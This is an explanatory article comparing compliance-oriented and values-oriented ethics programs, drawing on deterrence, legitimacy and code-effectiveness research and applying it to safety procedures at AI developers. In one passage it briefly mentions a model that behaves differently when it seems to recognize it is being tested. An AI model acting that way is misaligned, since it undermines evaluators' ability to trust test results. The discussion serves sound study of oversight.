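# Values-based and compliance-based safety programs inside AI developers

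## The two kinds of program

Companies, universities and government agencies run formal ethics programs, often called "compliance and ethics programs", to prevent staff from breaking the law, the organization's own rules or its public commitments. A compliance-oriented program relies on rules, detection of breaches and punishment, while a values-oriented program relies on shared values, the judgment of staff and support for people who try to do right. Scholars have argued over the merits of each since the 1990s. The argument now bears on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because protecting the public from a dangerous model depends partly on employees following safety procedures that outsiders can rarely observe.

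Programs usually have much the same parts. A written code sets out what staff must and must not do, and training teaches it to them. A reporting channel, such as a telephone hotline, a web form or a designated person, lets staff raise concerns with or without giving their names. Managers use monitoring, such as audits or access logs, to see whether people follow the rules. People who break the rules can be disciplined, with anything from a warning to dismissal. Somebody, often an ethics or compliance officer, is responsible for the whole program. *Corporate Ethics Programs as Control Systems* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, 1999) studied large US companies when these parts were spreading fast. In a survey from those years, 78 percent of the responding companies had a code of ethics, 51 percent had a telephone line for ethical concerns and 30 percent had an office for ethics and legal compliance.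 Nearly two-thirds of those offices dated from the 1990s.

### Legal compliance and organizational integrity

In her 1994 article "Managing for Organizational Integrity", Harvard Business School professor Lynn Sharp Paine drew the distinction that later writers have mostly followed. She argued that many companies had programs whose goal was to "prevent, detect, and punish legal violations" (quoted in Regan 2006, *Risky Business*). She thought a rule book did little about the problems that lead people to break the law. Paine instead proposed an integrity strategy based on "self-governance in accordance with a set of guiding principles". Managers who adopt it choose values that employees can accept, follow them in their own decisions, and build them into strategic plans, budgets, performance measures, promotion and pay. Researchers now usually call this a values orientation. She still treated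 legal compliance as one part of integrity.

The two kinds of program differ in how a company uses each part, such as the code of conduct. In compliance-oriented programs, which Killingsworth (2012) calls "command-and-control" in *Modeling the Message*, the code resembles a statute, with rules, procedures for following them and penalties. Killingsworth, a corporate lawyer, considers such documents absolutely necessary because employees have to know where the boundaries lie. A values-oriented code also has rules, but its drafters explain the purpose of the rules and expect staff to act on it in situations the wording doesn't cover.

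Regan, a law professor, illustrates the gap with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 1997 Enron was setting up an outside entity called Chewco and considered letting its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, invest in it. The company's lawyers advised that Fastow was an "executive officer" under securities regulations, so Enron would have to disclose his part. Enron then replaced him with a subordinate, Michael Kopper, and concluded that it need not disclose the arrangement because, on its reading, Kopper was not an executive officer. Someone who looked only at the regulation's wording could accept the switch, but someone who considered its purpose, which was to alert investors when top managers have a conflict of interest, would probably have disclosed Kopper's part too, since he depended on Fastow's goodwill.

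Judgment can also go wrong. Regan gives the example of John Gellene, a bankruptcy lawyer who left out of a mandatory disclosure his firm's work for another client with a tie to the case. He may have reasoned that the conflict was merely technical, but the rule existed to keep lawyers from making that decision themselves. Staff in a values-oriented program therefore need to know which rules leave room for judgment and which leave none, and that is harder to teach than either the rules or the values.

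Each program bases its training on its code of conduct. In a compliance-oriented program, staff learn the rules and the penalties for breaking them. Trainers in a values-oriented program spend more time on cases where rules conflict or no rule applies.

Compliance-oriented programs monitor employees to raise the chance of catching a breach. Managers who favor shared values also monitor, but they keep surveillance in the background so that employees feel trusted. According to Regan, these managers accept less aggressive enforcement so that people's own motives can guide their behavior.

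Lawyers and compliance officers tend to run compliance-based programs, while values-based programs put more of the work on ordinary managers. *Compliance & Ethics Programs*, Ethical Systems' overview of research for business, advises senior leaders to ask about two matters that a compliance officer cannot settle alone: how the company has treated star performers with poor ethical records, and whether it can point to profitable, lawful business that it turned down as unethical.

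After a breach, managers in both kinds of program may dismiss the offender. If they stop there, they treat the breach as one person's bad choice. Under Paine's approach, they also look for the sales targets, deadlines or pay schemes that made the breach likely, and change them.

### Mixed programs

Few real programs are purely one or the other. The American legal profession moved from mostly aspirations toward enforceable rules. Its 1908 canons of ethics consisted largely of aspirations; one canon required a lawyer to obey "his own conscience and not that of his client". In 1969 the American Bar Association combined aspirations with enforceable rules. In 1983 it dropped the aspirations, which critics had found vacuous and ineffective, and kept the rules. Regan observed that corporations, after a century of regulation by deterrence, were meanwhile becoming interested in values, so lawyers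 and corporations might be converging from opposite directions.

An employee can rate a program high on both compliance orientation and values orientation, or low on both, so researchers measure the two perceptions on separate scales. *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs* (Weaver and Treviño, 1999) did this at a large financial services company. Both perceptions were associated with good outcomes, but a values orientation was associated with more of them.

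It is hard to tell which kind of program a company has from its parts alone. An anonymous hotline, for example, could belong to either. If the posters list punishable offenses, calls go to the legal department, and staff hear about the line only when a colleague loses a job, employees will see it as a way to catch people. The company could also use the same hotline to take questions from people who are unsure whether a plan is right, pass them to someone who can help, and publish what changed as a result. Offering this help need not weaken enforcement. According to *Encouraging Ethics in Organizations*, a review of research on such programs, a supportive setting can make the compliance-oriented parts more effective.

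### The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines

American criminal law did much to spread these programs. The United States Sentencing Commission's guidelines for sentencing organizations took effect on November 1, 1991. Judges use them to set the range of a convicted company's fine, based on the seriousness of the offense and the company's culpability. Culpability rises if the company was involved in or tolerated the crime, has a criminal history, violated an order or obstructed justice. It falls if the company had an effective program to prevent and detect crime, or if it reported the offense, cooperated or accepted responsibility. Langevoort (2016) describes how federal prosecutors also came to consider the quality of a firm's program in decisions about charges and fines.

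The original test of a program was due diligence in preventing and detecting crime, which is close to a pure compliance orientation. Around 2001 the commissioners began considering whether to make ethics an explicit criterion, and they formed a 15-member advisory group. In 2002 Congress, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, directed them to make sure that the guidelines were sufficient to deter corporate crime. The amended text, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program*, adopted in April 2004, keeps due diligence and also requires a company to promote "an organizational culture that encourages ethical conduct". This brought something like Paine's contrast into the law, though in an odd form, because companies now also had to demonstrate their culture to prosecutors.

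The Commission's figures are limited evidence that compliance and ethics programs help organizations avoid prosecution. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) reviews the 4,946 organizations that federal courts sentenced from fiscal year 1992 through 2021. Of these, 89.6 percent had no compliance and ethics program, and only 11 organizations received a reduction for an effective one. It suggests that the lack of a program may contribute to prosecution. But 70.4 percent of the organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and firms of that size are the least likely to have a compliance office anyway. Prosecutors may also decline to charge a company because its program is good, which keeps it out of the data. The review has no comparison group of similar firms that were never charged.

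A legal reward for having a program also tempts companies to do just enough to qualify. Regan, following the legal scholar William Laufer, compares this to insurance, because the company pays for the program, shifts liability onto its employees and may then take less care than before. Courts and agencies have trouble telling a working program from a cosmetic one, so formal features alone can earn the reward. The result may be a program that exists on paper but does not affect decisions, which researchers call decoupling. In *Purpose-Driven Compliance*, Root Martinez (2026) objects to letting enforcement set the standard at all. She argues that enforcement authorities necessarily accept imperfect compliance and that companies need not settle for that. She wants companies to start from their own purpose and the risks that pursuing it creates.

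Weaver, Treviño and Cochran found that outside pressure was the stronger influence on a program's scope, while top management's commitment to ethics was the stronger influence on its orientation. This suggests that lawmakers can get companies to set up the parts of a program, but that top management mostly determines how staff understand them. Paine has since extended the point to boards of directors. In a chapter that revisits her 1994 article, she argues that the distinction between the two kinds of program still holds, though too few people understand it, and that a board's ordinary decisions determine whether a company can operate with integrity.

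### Misconduct at an AI developer

Like any large company, an AI developer faces misconduct such as fraud, harassment and insider trading. It also makes less common promises in its safety framework, a published policy on severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The framework sets out what the company tests for, which thresholds count and what it will do when a model reaches them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Staff who break these promises commit misconduct even if they break no law, so a program aimed only at crime, as the 1991 guidelines were, would miss that misconduct.

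Four invented cases show the range of misconduct. In the first, a framework requires a test for dangerous biological knowledge before every release. The launch is a week away, the new model seems much like the last one, and the team files the old result again. In the second, a manager answers an outside evaluator's questions about a model accurately but leaves out an internal result that would change the evaluator's conclusion. In the third, a researcher copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to an unapproved server because the approved one is slow. In the fourth, an engineer objects in writing to a release, and some months later her manager retaliates by moving her to a minor project, citing the needs of the team. Hiding an honest mistake in a test would also be misconduct, though the mistake itself would not.

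Rules and monitoring handle some of these cases better than others. The company can block any release that lacks a fresh, signed test report, and it can use access logs to detect that someone copied the weights. It is harder to catch someone misleading an evaluator, because the person best placed to notice the omission is the one who made it. The company can easily forbid retaliation, but it is hard to prove because managers often reassign people for legitimate reasons. In a case like Enron's, a team could keep a model just below the amount of training computation at which the framework requires tests, and an audit against the rule's wording would find no breach.

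For conduct of this kind, a company depends heavily on its reporting channel, because often only a few technical staff have the evidence. It also depends on its safety culture, the shared attitudes and practices that determine whether safety gets priority when it competes with other goals. At an AI developer, the main competing goal is usually speed.

### What "better" would mean

The claim that one kind of program works better than the other needs three things filled in before anyone can test it.

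Comparing the two kinds of program requires deciding what misconduct they should reduce. Padded expense claims are common, but each costs little. Someone may conceal a test result only once in several years, yet that may matter far more than all the padded claims together. Most research on ethics programs concerns everyday misconduct across many employees, so a program could do well in that research and still fail to prevent the rare acts that worry people about AI. Some outcomes are also ambiguous. A rise in hotline reports can mean that misconduct has grown or that staff have begun to trust the hotline.

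Studies also differ in how they measure misconduct. Researchers can ask employees what they have seen or done, watch how people behave in an experiment, or count the violations that a company or regulator records. Surveys suffer from same-source bias, a false or inflated correlation that occurs when one person reports both the cause and the effect. For example, an employee who likes the company may rate its values highly and also recall little wrongdoing. Recorded violations depend on how hard anyone looked, so stricter monitoring can make a company's record look worse while its conduct improves. Reputation is also unreliable. Ethical Systems points out that several companies won praise for exemplary ethics while engaged in serious wrongdoing that came out only later. It also points out that vendors of compliance services produce or commission much of the survey research in the field.

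The last is what the program is compared with. A values-oriented program might do better than no program, a program that exists only on paper, or strict audits, and these are quite different results. Most of the companies that researchers study already have rules and penalties, so a finding in favor of values usually means that values helped when added to enforcement. It does not show what would happen at a developer that relied on values and gave up its audits. Similarly, if punishment works poorly in an office with weak penalties, that does not show how staff would respond to strong ones. An AI developer that already has a framework, access controls and a hotline only has to decide whether additional money and managers' attention would prevent more misconduct if put into tighter checks or into the conditions that encourage staff to raise problems themselves.

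## Theory: why punishment or shared values might change conduct

The choice between tighter checks and shared values depends partly on why people break rules. Supporters of compliance-oriented programs tend to assume that people weigh what they would gain by breaking a rule against the risk of punishment. Supporters of values-oriented programs tend to assume that most people will follow rules they believe in, even when nobody checks.

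### Deterrence

In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) formally modeled the comparison of gain and risk. Killingsworth recounts that Becker got the idea in New York, when he realized that parking illegally for a short stop made economic sense, given the price of a garage, the price of a ticket and the chance of getting one.

In the model, a person commits an offense if its expected utility, the average satisfaction it brings after allowing for risk, exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker writes the expected utility of an offense as:

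p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the offender's income from the offense, including any psychological reward, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the probability of conviction, and U converts money into satisfaction. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the probability of conviction times the punishment.

Suppose an engineer could file last month's result instead of rerunning a required safety test. Skipping the test is worth $5,000 to her, counting the free week and a likelier bonus, but she would lose $100,000 in pay and reputation if an auditor caught her. If auditors catch half of such cases, the expected penalty is $50,000, and she runs the test. If they catch only 2 percent, it is $2,000, and she skips the test. The break-even point is a 5 percent chance of detection.

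The company could restore deterrence by catching more than 5 percent of cases or by raising the penalty above $250,000. Doubling either the chance of detection or the penalty would raise the expected penalty only to $4,000. Becker showed that equal percentage increases in the two have the same effect on people who are neutral about risk. People who dislike risk respond more to a heavier penalty, and people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of detection. Judges often say that a higher chance of detection deters better than a heavier penalty, and Becker pointed out that if they are right, offenders must on balance like risk.

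Detection costs money, so if offenders are risk-neutral, a government could in theory save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few extremely hard. A company has little room to do this, because dismissal is usually close to the worst punishment it can impose. Killingsworth adds that staff report less misconduct when they consider a punishment unfairly harsh. At an AI developer, a colleague is often the person most likely to notice a skipped test, so a heavier penalty could lower the chance of detection. The colleague also gains little by reporting and risks retaliation, so if she is purely self-interested, she keeps quiet unless the company protects or rewards her.

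People do not calculate this carefully. Killingsworth notes that they overvalue immediate rewards and undervalue remote consequences. If the engineer discounts by half a penalty that might come next year, the break-even chance of detection rises from 5 to 10 percent. Becker assumed only that offenses fall when detection or punishment rises, not that people have perfect knowledge or calculate quickly. Errors of this kind make deterrence less efficient but do not reverse it.

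Becker also asked how many offenses a society should permit, since preventing all of them would cost more than it saved. Root Martinez complains that companies accept some misconduct, but doing so may be sensible for padded expense claims. When a company tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, however, the possible harm is so large that checking every result would be justified by Becker's reasoning.

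Finding the right level of enforcement takes data that organizations rarely have. While drafting its guidelines, the U.S. Sentencing Commission considered basing fines on the harm from an offense and the probability of detection. According to Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, the proposal was unworkable because nobody could measure all the harm or reliably estimate how often offenders were caught. An AI developer has the same problem because it cannot count the skipped tests it never discovered.

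### Legitimacy and value congruence

In *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, the psychologist Tom Tyler (2005) argues that many people follow rules that stand in their way even when they have no chance of being caught. Penalties alone would not explain this. Tyler distinguishes general compliance, how often employees follow rules across all situations, from voluntary deference, following a rule even when nobody would know if they broke it. He attributes voluntary deference mainly to two beliefs.

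Legitimacy and value congruence may each lead employees to follow safety rules. Legitimacy is the belief that those who make and enforce the rules are entitled to be obeyed. An engineer may think a particular test is pointless and still run it because she accepts that the safety team has the right to require it. Value congruence is the match an employee sees between personal moral values and the organization's. Another engineer may have a low opinion of the safety team and run the same test because he thinks it is wrong to release a model without testing it.

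Becker's model has some room for such motives. It contains a catch-all variable that covers willingness to commit an illegal act, and Becker mentions that education might make people more law-abiding. If skipping the test would trouble the engineer's conscience as much as losing $6,000, she would run it even if the company had no auditors. The two theories therefore disagree more about whether a company can strengthen conscience, and whether penalties weaken it, than about whether conscience matters.

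Tyler thinks companies can strengthen it through procedural justice, the fairness with which they make and carry out decisions. Employees judge this partly by the quality of decisions, such as whether managers are neutral, rely on facts and apply rules consistently, and partly by the quality of treatment, such as politeness and respect for their rights. For both, they look at the organization's formal rules and at how their own supervisors behave.

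Fair treatment affects conduct through identity, because people take it as a sign of their standing in a group. Employees who feel respected can safely identify with the company, which makes them more willing to accept its authority and see its values as close to their own. Suppose an engineer objects to a release and is overruled. If her manager heard her out, answered with test data and held a favored team to the same standard last month, she may still regard the release process as legitimate, and she is more likely to raise her next concern. If the manager brushed her off, she may start following release rules only when someone checks.

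Tyler contrasts this with the view that employees support whichever employer gives them the best pay and promotions. His account has practical appeal because fair treatment, unlike bonuses, is not scarce, so a manager can refuse a request and still keep the employee's trust. He bases his case largely on employee surveys, in which ethical beliefs outweighed sanctions. It is less certain that fair procedures cause people to comply. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed newer research on police and citizens and still saw a lack of evidence that the association is causal. People who already respect authority may simply be quicker to see it as fair.

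Tyler notes that moral values do little to stop acts that employees do not regard as immoral, such as using copyrighted software illegally or stealing from an employer to make up for unfair treatment. A researcher who copies model weights to a faster but unapproved server may likewise see nothing wrong in it, and then only legitimacy or a penalty would stop her. The theory also assumes that leaders want the rules followed. At a company like Enron they may not, and employees who notice become less committed to the rules too. Tyler thinks it is then up to outsiders, such as lawyers, accountants and regulators, to get the rules followed.

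### How sanctions can backfire

Crowding out is the weakening of a moral motive when a penalty or payment is attached to the same act. It could make enforcement counterproductive in the engineer's case. With no audits, her conscience, valued at $6,000, outweighs the $5,000 she gains by skipping the test, so she runs it. Audits with a 2 percent chance of detection add an expected penalty of $2,000. If her conscience is unchanged, the total deterrent rises to $8,000. But if the audits lead her to see the test as paperwork and the value of her conscience falls to $2,000, the total drops to $4,000 and she skips the test. Audits that caught half of all cases would deter her even then. Crowding out is therefore most dangerous where enforcement is weak, as it tends to be for acts that are hard to detect.

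A penalty can make a moral duty seem like something people can pay to avoid. Killingsworth cites an experiment in which day care centers began to fine parents for picking up their children late, and lateness nearly doubled. Parents could now regard lateness as something they paid for. He argues that a compliance program centered on punishment similarly encourages staff to weigh personal risk against reward, so that following the rules seems negotiable if the reward is large enough.

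The effect of a penalty depends largely on what people infer from it. Samuel Bowles, an economist, argues in *The Moral Economy* that fines and rewards crowd out moral motives when they convey that self-interest is expected, or that the employer thinks its workers are lazy. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), Bowles and Polanía-Reyes write that incentives can also threaten people's sense of autonomy and change the preferences they learn over time. Their review of fifty experiments found some cases of crowding in, where incentives strengthened moral motives, but these were less common. They conclude that well-designed fines can avoid the damage and may even help. A company might get closer to this by explaining what a test protects against before announcing the penalty for skipping it.

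Employees may also see heavy monitoring as a sign of distrust. Killingsworth warns that they can resent managers or behave as badly as managers expect. Tyler adds that monitoring creates conflict between the staff who run the surveillance and the staff under it, and that sanctions give people a reason to hide what they do. The company then needs more surveillance to maintain the same chance of detection. An AI developer that punishes every late or failed test might get neater records but hear less about real problems.

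Haugh (2017) argues in *The Criminalization of Compliance* that when companies copy the criminal law, they make it easier for people to justify wrongdoing to themselves, because they also import the features that make people doubt the law's legitimacy. Most white-collar offenders think of themselves as good people, so before they break the law they need a rationalization that squares the act with that self-image. A researcher who thinks that the compliance office punishes trivial mistakes and spares senior staff, for example, has an excuse ready when she wants to ignore it.

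### How shared values can fail

Values are vaguer than rules. An engineer asked to "put safety first" still has to judge whether last month's test result is recent enough, and two sincere people could answer differently. Appeals to values may also fail to persuade staff. Langevoort argues that corporate cultures resist both ethical appeals and "tone at the top", the example senior leaders set, partly because of biased beliefs about how firms succeed. Staff who think their company wins by releasing models first may assume a speech about safety is meant for outsiders.

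Vagueness leaves room for self-serving interpretation. Ting Zhang, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School argue that people keep a mental ledger of their good conduct and use it to excuse lapses, as Compliance Week reported. Pressure to deliver immediately makes this more likely. At an AI developer, the mission can be the excuse. An engineer who believes the world is safer if her careful company stays ahead of careless rivals could conclude that skipping a test serves safety. The more sincerely she holds the company's values, the more convincing this reasoning may seem.

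Zhang and her colleagues also warn that appeals to values can fail when other parts of the organization contradict them. If a company praises integrity but pays employees by quarterly sales targets, they may neglect the values and cheat in areas where they had not cheated before.

Shared values also spread through peer pressure, which can encourage bad conduct as well as good. The NYU essay *The (Il)legitimacy of Compliance?* describes how influential colleagues can pass on their rationalizations for misconduct where supervision is weak. In a close-knit team with a strong sense of mission, someone with doubts may take her colleagues' confidence as evidence that she is wrong, or may not want to seem disloyal.

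Finally, a company that relies only on values has no way to deter someone who does not hold them. A person who plans to sell model weights will sit through the training and sign the code of conduct. Honest employees can also hold very different values. *Reframing Compliance for a Polarized World* (Baer, 2025) describes political polarization as a new challenge for compliance programs in the United States. A company whose staff disagree about politics may find it harder to assume that they share other values.

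### The paradox of control

Stansbury and Barry (2007), in *Ethics Programs and the Paradox of Control*, argue that ethics programs, as systems of control, may weaken employees' ability and motivation to use their own moral judgment, especially in novel situations. They distinguish coercive control, which forces people to comply, from enabling control, which helps them do their work well, and use this distinction to help explain how compliance-based and values-based programs differ. They expect coercive control to make programs less effective at preventing misbehavior.

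They discuss three dangers. The first is indoctrination, in which employees absorb the company's view of what is right without examining it. This is arguably a greater risk in a values-oriented program, which aims at beliefs as well as conduct. The second is that ethics can become politicized, for instance if managers use accusations of unethical conduct to win internal disputes. The third is an atrophy of competence, because employees who always look up the answer or ask the ethics office get little practice at working one out.

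Loss of practice may not matter much for the engineer and her test, because she already has a rule to follow. It matters more if an evaluator notices that a model behaves differently when it seems to recognize a test, and the company's safety framework does not cover whether the results still count. An evaluator used to thinking about the purpose of testing would probably raise the problem, while one used to completing checklists might file the result because the checklist doesn't cover it.

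The argument is theoretical and does not imply that fewer rules would produce better judgment. Staff could follow strict rules on testing and still practice judgment if trainers explained the reasons for the rules and discussed hard cases with them.

### Paper programs

In a second study from 1999, which Krawiec cites, Weaver, Treviño and Cochran found that outside pressure on companies tended to produce formal features, such as ethics codes, that the companies did not integrate into their ordinary activities.

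Krawiec explains that cosmetic compliance programs persist because authorities struggle to tell them from working ones. A cosmetic program can earn the same legal reward, which under the guidelines as they stood in 2001 could cut a convicted company's fine by up to 60 percent. A company may therefore want to appear compliant while it continues to profit from misconduct. Managers may also gain personally from misconduct while the company bears most of the losses. Even honest companies may have to buy costly programs that do little, because they risk harsher penalties without them.

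Stucke's *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs* (2014) raises the concern that the government's incentive leads companies to copy one another's programs and crowds out the ethical norms that would deter misconduct. On this view, crowding out can affect whole companies as well as individuals.

A compliance program that exists mainly on paper can do harm. *The Dangers of Decoupling* (MacLean and Behnam, 2010) examines a large financial services firm where deceptive sales practices were widespread. The firm's compliance program was cut off from its core business but still made the firm look legitimate. Behind that appearance, deception became an established way of working, and the firm eventually lost its legitimacy with outsiders. The study builds a theory from this single case, so it shows how such a decline can happen but not how often. *When Organizations Don't Walk Their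 Talk* (MacLean, Litzky and Holderness, 2015), a later survey of 182 professionals, linked paper programs to cynicism and unethical behavior.

Programs that exist only on paper fail under both main theories. They leave the chance of detecting violations close to zero, and employees who see managers ignore the program have little reason to regard it as legitimate. Such programs may still have some use, since an engineer can quote a published safety promise to a manager who is about to break it.

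### Predictions

The theories lead to different expectations about what staff will do when other conditions are equal.

| Theory | When nobody is watching | Reporting of concerns | Cases no rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Staff break a rule when they gain by it | Staff report if the reward exceeds the risk of retaliation | Staff do what benefits them, since no penalty applies |
| Legitimacy and value congruence | Staff follow rules they accept as legitimate or morally right | Staff report if they expect a fair hearing | Staff act on shared values; legitimacy alone gives little guidance |
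| Crowding out | Staff follow rules less after the company adds weak penalties | Staff report less if they come to see it as a paid service | Staff look for what the penalties leave out |
| Paradox of control | Staff follow familiar rules as before | Staff report listed breaches and overlook unfamiliar problems | Staff judge poorly or wait for instructions |
| Paper programs | Staff respond to targets and peers, whatever the code requires | Staff stay silent because they expect no action | Staff respond to targets and peers |

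## Surveys of employees

Most of the evidence on these predictions comes from questionnaires. Researchers ask employees how they see their company's ethics program and its managers, and whether they follow the rules or have seen colleagues break them. They then measure how closely the answers correlate. This method can detect misconduct that auditors did not record, and it has produced the best-known findings in favor of values-based programs.

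### Values orientation and compliance orientation

Weaver and Treviño's *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs* reports a survey of employees at a financial services company. Employees who saw the company's ethics program as affirming ethical values gave better answers on seven outcomes, which covered both attitudes and behavior. Those who saw it as compliance-oriented gave better answers on four of the seven. Seeing the program as values-oriented also generally made the larger unique contribution, meaning the part of an outcome that one perception predicts and the other does not.

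The count of seven against four is rough because it treats weak and strong links the same. The compliance orientation still has a fairly good record. If rules and penalties mainly crowded out good motives, the employees who noticed them most should have given worse answers than their colleagues, but they gave better answers on these four outcomes.

Willingness to report misconduct depended on the interaction of the two orientations, so its link with one orientation changed with the strength of the other. On this evidence, an AI developer could not predict how tougher discipline would affect whether staff report skipped tests without knowing whether they think the company cares about ethics.

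Treviño and Weaver also surveyed employees at six large American companies with Gibson and Toffler. In *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (1999), they concluded that a values-based approach rooted in company culture worked best. Where it was in place, employees reported less unethical and illegal behavior, sought ethical advice more often, and were more willing to bring managers bad news or report violations. The critical factors were leaders committed to ethics, fair treatment of employees, rewards for ethical conduct, concern for people outside the company, and actions that matched policies.

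Most of these ingredients are things managers do rather than parts of a program. According to Killingsworth, the researchers measured nine features of company culture, and all nine were associated with better results on all seven of the survey's goals. Culture mattered more than the type of program. One of the nine features was whether the company rewarded ethical behavior and punished unethical behavior, so the culture associated with these results included enforcement. Killingsworth adds that in separate research by Treviño's team, employees who thought their workplace was fair saw much less misconduct, and fairness was even more strongly linked to reporting.

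Programs did worst where employees believed the programs existed only to protect top management from blame, and where the culture centered on unquestioning obedience and self-interest. If a developer makes its engineers sign a statement that they ran every test in the safety framework, but sets deadlines that leave no time for the tests, the engineers may conclude that the signatures exist so that managers can blame them later. They would then have little reason to report a skipped test, because the report would only give managers someone to blame.

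Workforce's *How Your Ethics Programs Are Perceived* (1999) describes what appears to be the same survey. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm, questioned more than 2,800 employees of six companies. The survey reportedly found that an ethics program can lead to more unethical conduct than having no program if employees think it protects top management. The survey cannot fully support this comparison, because all six companies had ethics programs.

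### Legitimacy, shared values and penalties

In *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (2005), Tyler and Steven Blader, a management scholar at New York University, tested the two main theories of rule-following against each other. They compared a command-and-control model, in which staff respond to the risk of being caught and the consequences, with a self-regulatory model, in which staff respond to whether they see the company as legitimate and share its values.

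Tyler and Blader first surveyed 540 employees in one division of a multinational bank, and they describe the questions in an article for NYU's Stern School of Business. Employees said how often they followed their supervisor's policies (compliance), how often they did so when nobody would know (deference), and how often they neglected work rules (rule-breaking). To measure command and control, Tyler and Blader asked how much attention supervisors paid to rule-following and how much it would hurt an employee if a breach came to light. Like Becker, they allowed for the possibility that a penalty matters only when detection is likely. In the bank, legitimacy and value congruence predicted rule-following better than detection and consequences did.

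A national survey of 4,430 employees and 831 supervisors followed, according to Institute for PR's *Employee Rule Adherence*, a summary of the research. Legitimacy and value congruence were again associated with better conduct on all three measures, legitimacy slightly more strongly. This time, employees who expected supervisors to notice what they did also reported better conduct on all three measures, while the expected consequences had a small effect on compliance and rule-breaking only. When Tyler and Blader compared the two models as wholes, the self-regulatory model had more influence on deference and rule-breaking, but command and control had more influence on compliance, a result they had not predicted.

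That exception makes sense because somebody might notice a violation in many of the situations that compliance covers, but in none of those that deference covers. An AI developer could therefore expect audits to work fairly well at getting teams to file a new test report before each release, but much less well at getting a manager to tell an outside evaluator everything relevant.

Detection may have mattered nationally but not at the bank because people in a single division work under similar supervision. If they all expect about the same chance of detection, that expectation cannot explain why some follow the rules more than others.

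Killingsworth summarizes the research as showing that legitimacy and a sense of right and wrong motivated over 80 percent of compliance choices, while fear of punishment or hope of reward drove less than 20 percent. However, statistical models of this kind divide up variance, meaning the differences between employees, rather than the choices each employee makes. The two figures are probably shares of the variance that the surveys could explain, not of the total variance.

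Tyler gives a lower estimate, based on earlier workplace research with Blader, that incentives at work explain about 10 percent of the variance in employee behavior (a correlation of about 0.3). A review of drug laws by the psychologist Robert MacCoun estimated that deterrence explains about 5 percent of the variance in drug use (a correlation of about 0.2). Tyler (2024) still cites MacCoun's figure, but also writes that deterrence can and often does work. In his account, the likelihood of punishment matters most, then its speed, then its severity. The national survey is consistent with this order, since detection mattered more than consequences.

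Penalties can affect behavior substantially even when they explain only a small share of variance. If every engineer at a company believed that auditors caught half of all skipped tests, this belief would explain none of the differences between engineers, yet many of them might start to skip tests if the audits stopped. Tyler (2014) accepts much of this in *Reducing corporate criminality*, writing that nobody knows how much illegal behavior would occur without any risk of punishment, and that sanctions might have more influence if society spent enough on enforcing them.

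The Institute for PR goes well beyond Tyler and Blader's findings when it advises managers to reduce or eliminate monitoring because penalties may undermine employees' own motives. Tyler and Blader observed no company that gave up monitoring, and in their national survey, employees who expected supervisors to notice their conduct behaved better. Tyler concluded that employees' own motives and external incentives together explain rule-following better than either does alone.

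The measure of legitimacy has a different problem, because one of the statements employees rated was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". An engineer who would refuse an order to skip a safety test might well disagree and so lower her company's legitimacy score, while an employee who always obeyed would raise it. Treviño and colleagues found that a culture of unquestioning obedience was among the most harmful things a company could have. The two findings are compatible if legitimacy means respect for fair rules, but a scale that gives higher scores for obedience does not distinguish that respect from submission.

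### When codes and enforcement matter

Muel Kaptein, a professor of business ethics at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, studied what makes a code of ethics effective. He and Mark Schwartz had earlier reviewed 79 studies, of which 35 percent found codes effective, 16 percent found a weak relationship, 33 percent found no significant relationship and 14 percent had mixed results. One study found that a code could do harm.

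Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, surveyed 2,390 members of an American panel who worked for organizations with more than 200 employees. They reported how often in the past 12 months they had seen, or had first-hand knowledge of, 15 kinds of misconduct, such as making misleading promises to customers or trading shares on inside information. Kaptein asked about other people's conduct because respondents tend to give flattering accounts of their own. He also asked whether the company had a code, how many issues it covered, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether managers acted on it in their daily work.

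The table shows each factor's simple correlation with observed misconduct and its coefficient in Kaptein's model of all six factors together. A negative number means the factor is associated with less misconduct.

| Factor | Correlation on its own | Coefficient with all six factors |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a code | −0.150 | +0.051 |
| Frequency of formal communication | −0.167 | +0.056 |
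| Number of issues in the code | −0.300 | −0.055 |
| Quality of communication | −0.388 | −0.097 |
| Senior managers embed the code | −0.466 | −0.167 |
| Local managers embed the code | −0.523 | −0.365 |

Having a code explained only about 2 percent of the variance in observed misconduct. Adding the quality of communication (whether employees found information on the code accessible, clear and useful) raised the total by 11 percentage points, and adding the conduct of managers raised it by another 13. The full model in the published version, *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein 2011), explained 32 percent.

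The positive signs in the last column mean that among employees with the same ratings of their managers and of the quality of communication, those whose company had a code or sent more messages about it saw slightly more misconduct. Frequent messages may make employees cynical when nothing else changes. Kaptein also considers two less worrying explanations. Companies may adopt codes because they already have a problem, and a code may help employees recognize misconduct.

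Immediate managers mattered more than senior ones. When immediate managers actively embedded the code, employees saw relatively little misconduct even if senior managers did little to embed it. When neither group embedded it, no other feature of the code made a significant difference. Tyler similarly reports that employees tended to see their own supervisors as fair even when those supervisors applied company policies that the employees thought unfair. At an AI developer, the managers who run each research group may therefore influence conduct more than the safety team's written framework does.

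Kaptein's measure of embedding combines values and enforcement. Its six questions covered whether managers were role models, set reasonable goals and were approachable, and whether they knew what kind of behavior went on and would respond appropriately to improper conduct. He did not compare codes that stress values with codes that stress rules, and he names this as a topic for later research.

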